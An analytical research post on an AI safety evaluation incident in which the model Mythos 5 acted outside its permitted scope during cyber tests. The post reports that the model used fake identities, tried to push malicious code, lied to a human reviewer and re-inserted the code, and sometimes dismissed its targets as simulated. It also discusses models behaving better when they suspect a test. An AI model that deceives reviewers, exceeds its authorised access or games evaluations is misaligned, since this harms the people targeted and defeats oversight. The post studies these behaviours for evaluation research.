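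A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, while one that believes its surroundings are simulated may behave worse. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its rate of 32% may be higher than it would be on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said this when it was not in one.

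### Anthropic's second assessment

Anthropic published its own analysis of the institute's incident on the same day in October. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected to the malicious code, the model called the problem an honest mistake, appeared to correct it, and then tried to add the code again.

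This dishonesty towards other people is much easier to establish than dishonesty in the model's own reasoning. Mythos 5 adapted its messages to each objection to get the code accepted, and it is hard to describe this without saying it was trying to deceive the reviewer. But we can't infer from the deception whether the model thought the reviewer was real, because it could tell the same lies to a simulated person.

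Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have helped, while the institute cannot rule out that the newer models were careful only because they recognised a test. In September, Anthropic separately reported that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not included. This is some evidence that the improvement was real, unless the extra training also made models better at recognising such tests.

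The size of the improvement is uncertain too. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, which could not be solved within the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In the institute's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs. The two sets of tests measured somewhat different actions, but their results differ so much that any single rate is a poor guide to how these models would behave elsewhere.

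### Error, bias, pretence or no belief

One way to compare the remaining explanations is to apply Dennett's test and check whether attributing a belief in the simulation helps predict what each model did. It predicted the actions of Anthropic's research model well, because that model stopped or continued depending on what it wrote about the internet in its reasoning. It predicted Mythos 5's actions badly, because Mythos 5 usually acted the same way whether it called the target simulated or admitted that it might be real. Mythos 5 may have had only an unstable tendency to say that things were simulated, which sometimes affected its actions.

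This is close to having no belief, but Mythos 5 still had a goal. It tried one method after another to get the flag, and its messages to the reviewer served the same purpose. To be pretending, the model would have to know that the target was real and write as if it weren't. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware in its reasoning of misleading anyone during the September case, and the internal evidence for hidden doubts was weak.

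A bias towards finishing the task fits the most results, but so does a bias towards continuing whatever the model was already doing. An experimenter could distinguish the two by offering Mythos 5, in the middle of an attack, an easier and permitted way to get the flag. A model biased towards finishing should switch to the easier way, while one biased towards continuing should often keep attacking. Offering to let the model end the task without penalty would test the same difference, since only a bias towards finishing would give it a reason to refuse.

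In all these incidents, the chain of thought was a fairly good guide to what the model was trying to get. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned exercise, and the actions fit what the models wrote about looking for the flag. Mythos 5's written reasoning was a much less reliable guide to why it treated attacking someone to get the flag as acceptable. A model has to keep track of what it is trying to get to plan its next step, but it can continue an attack with a bad justification or none.
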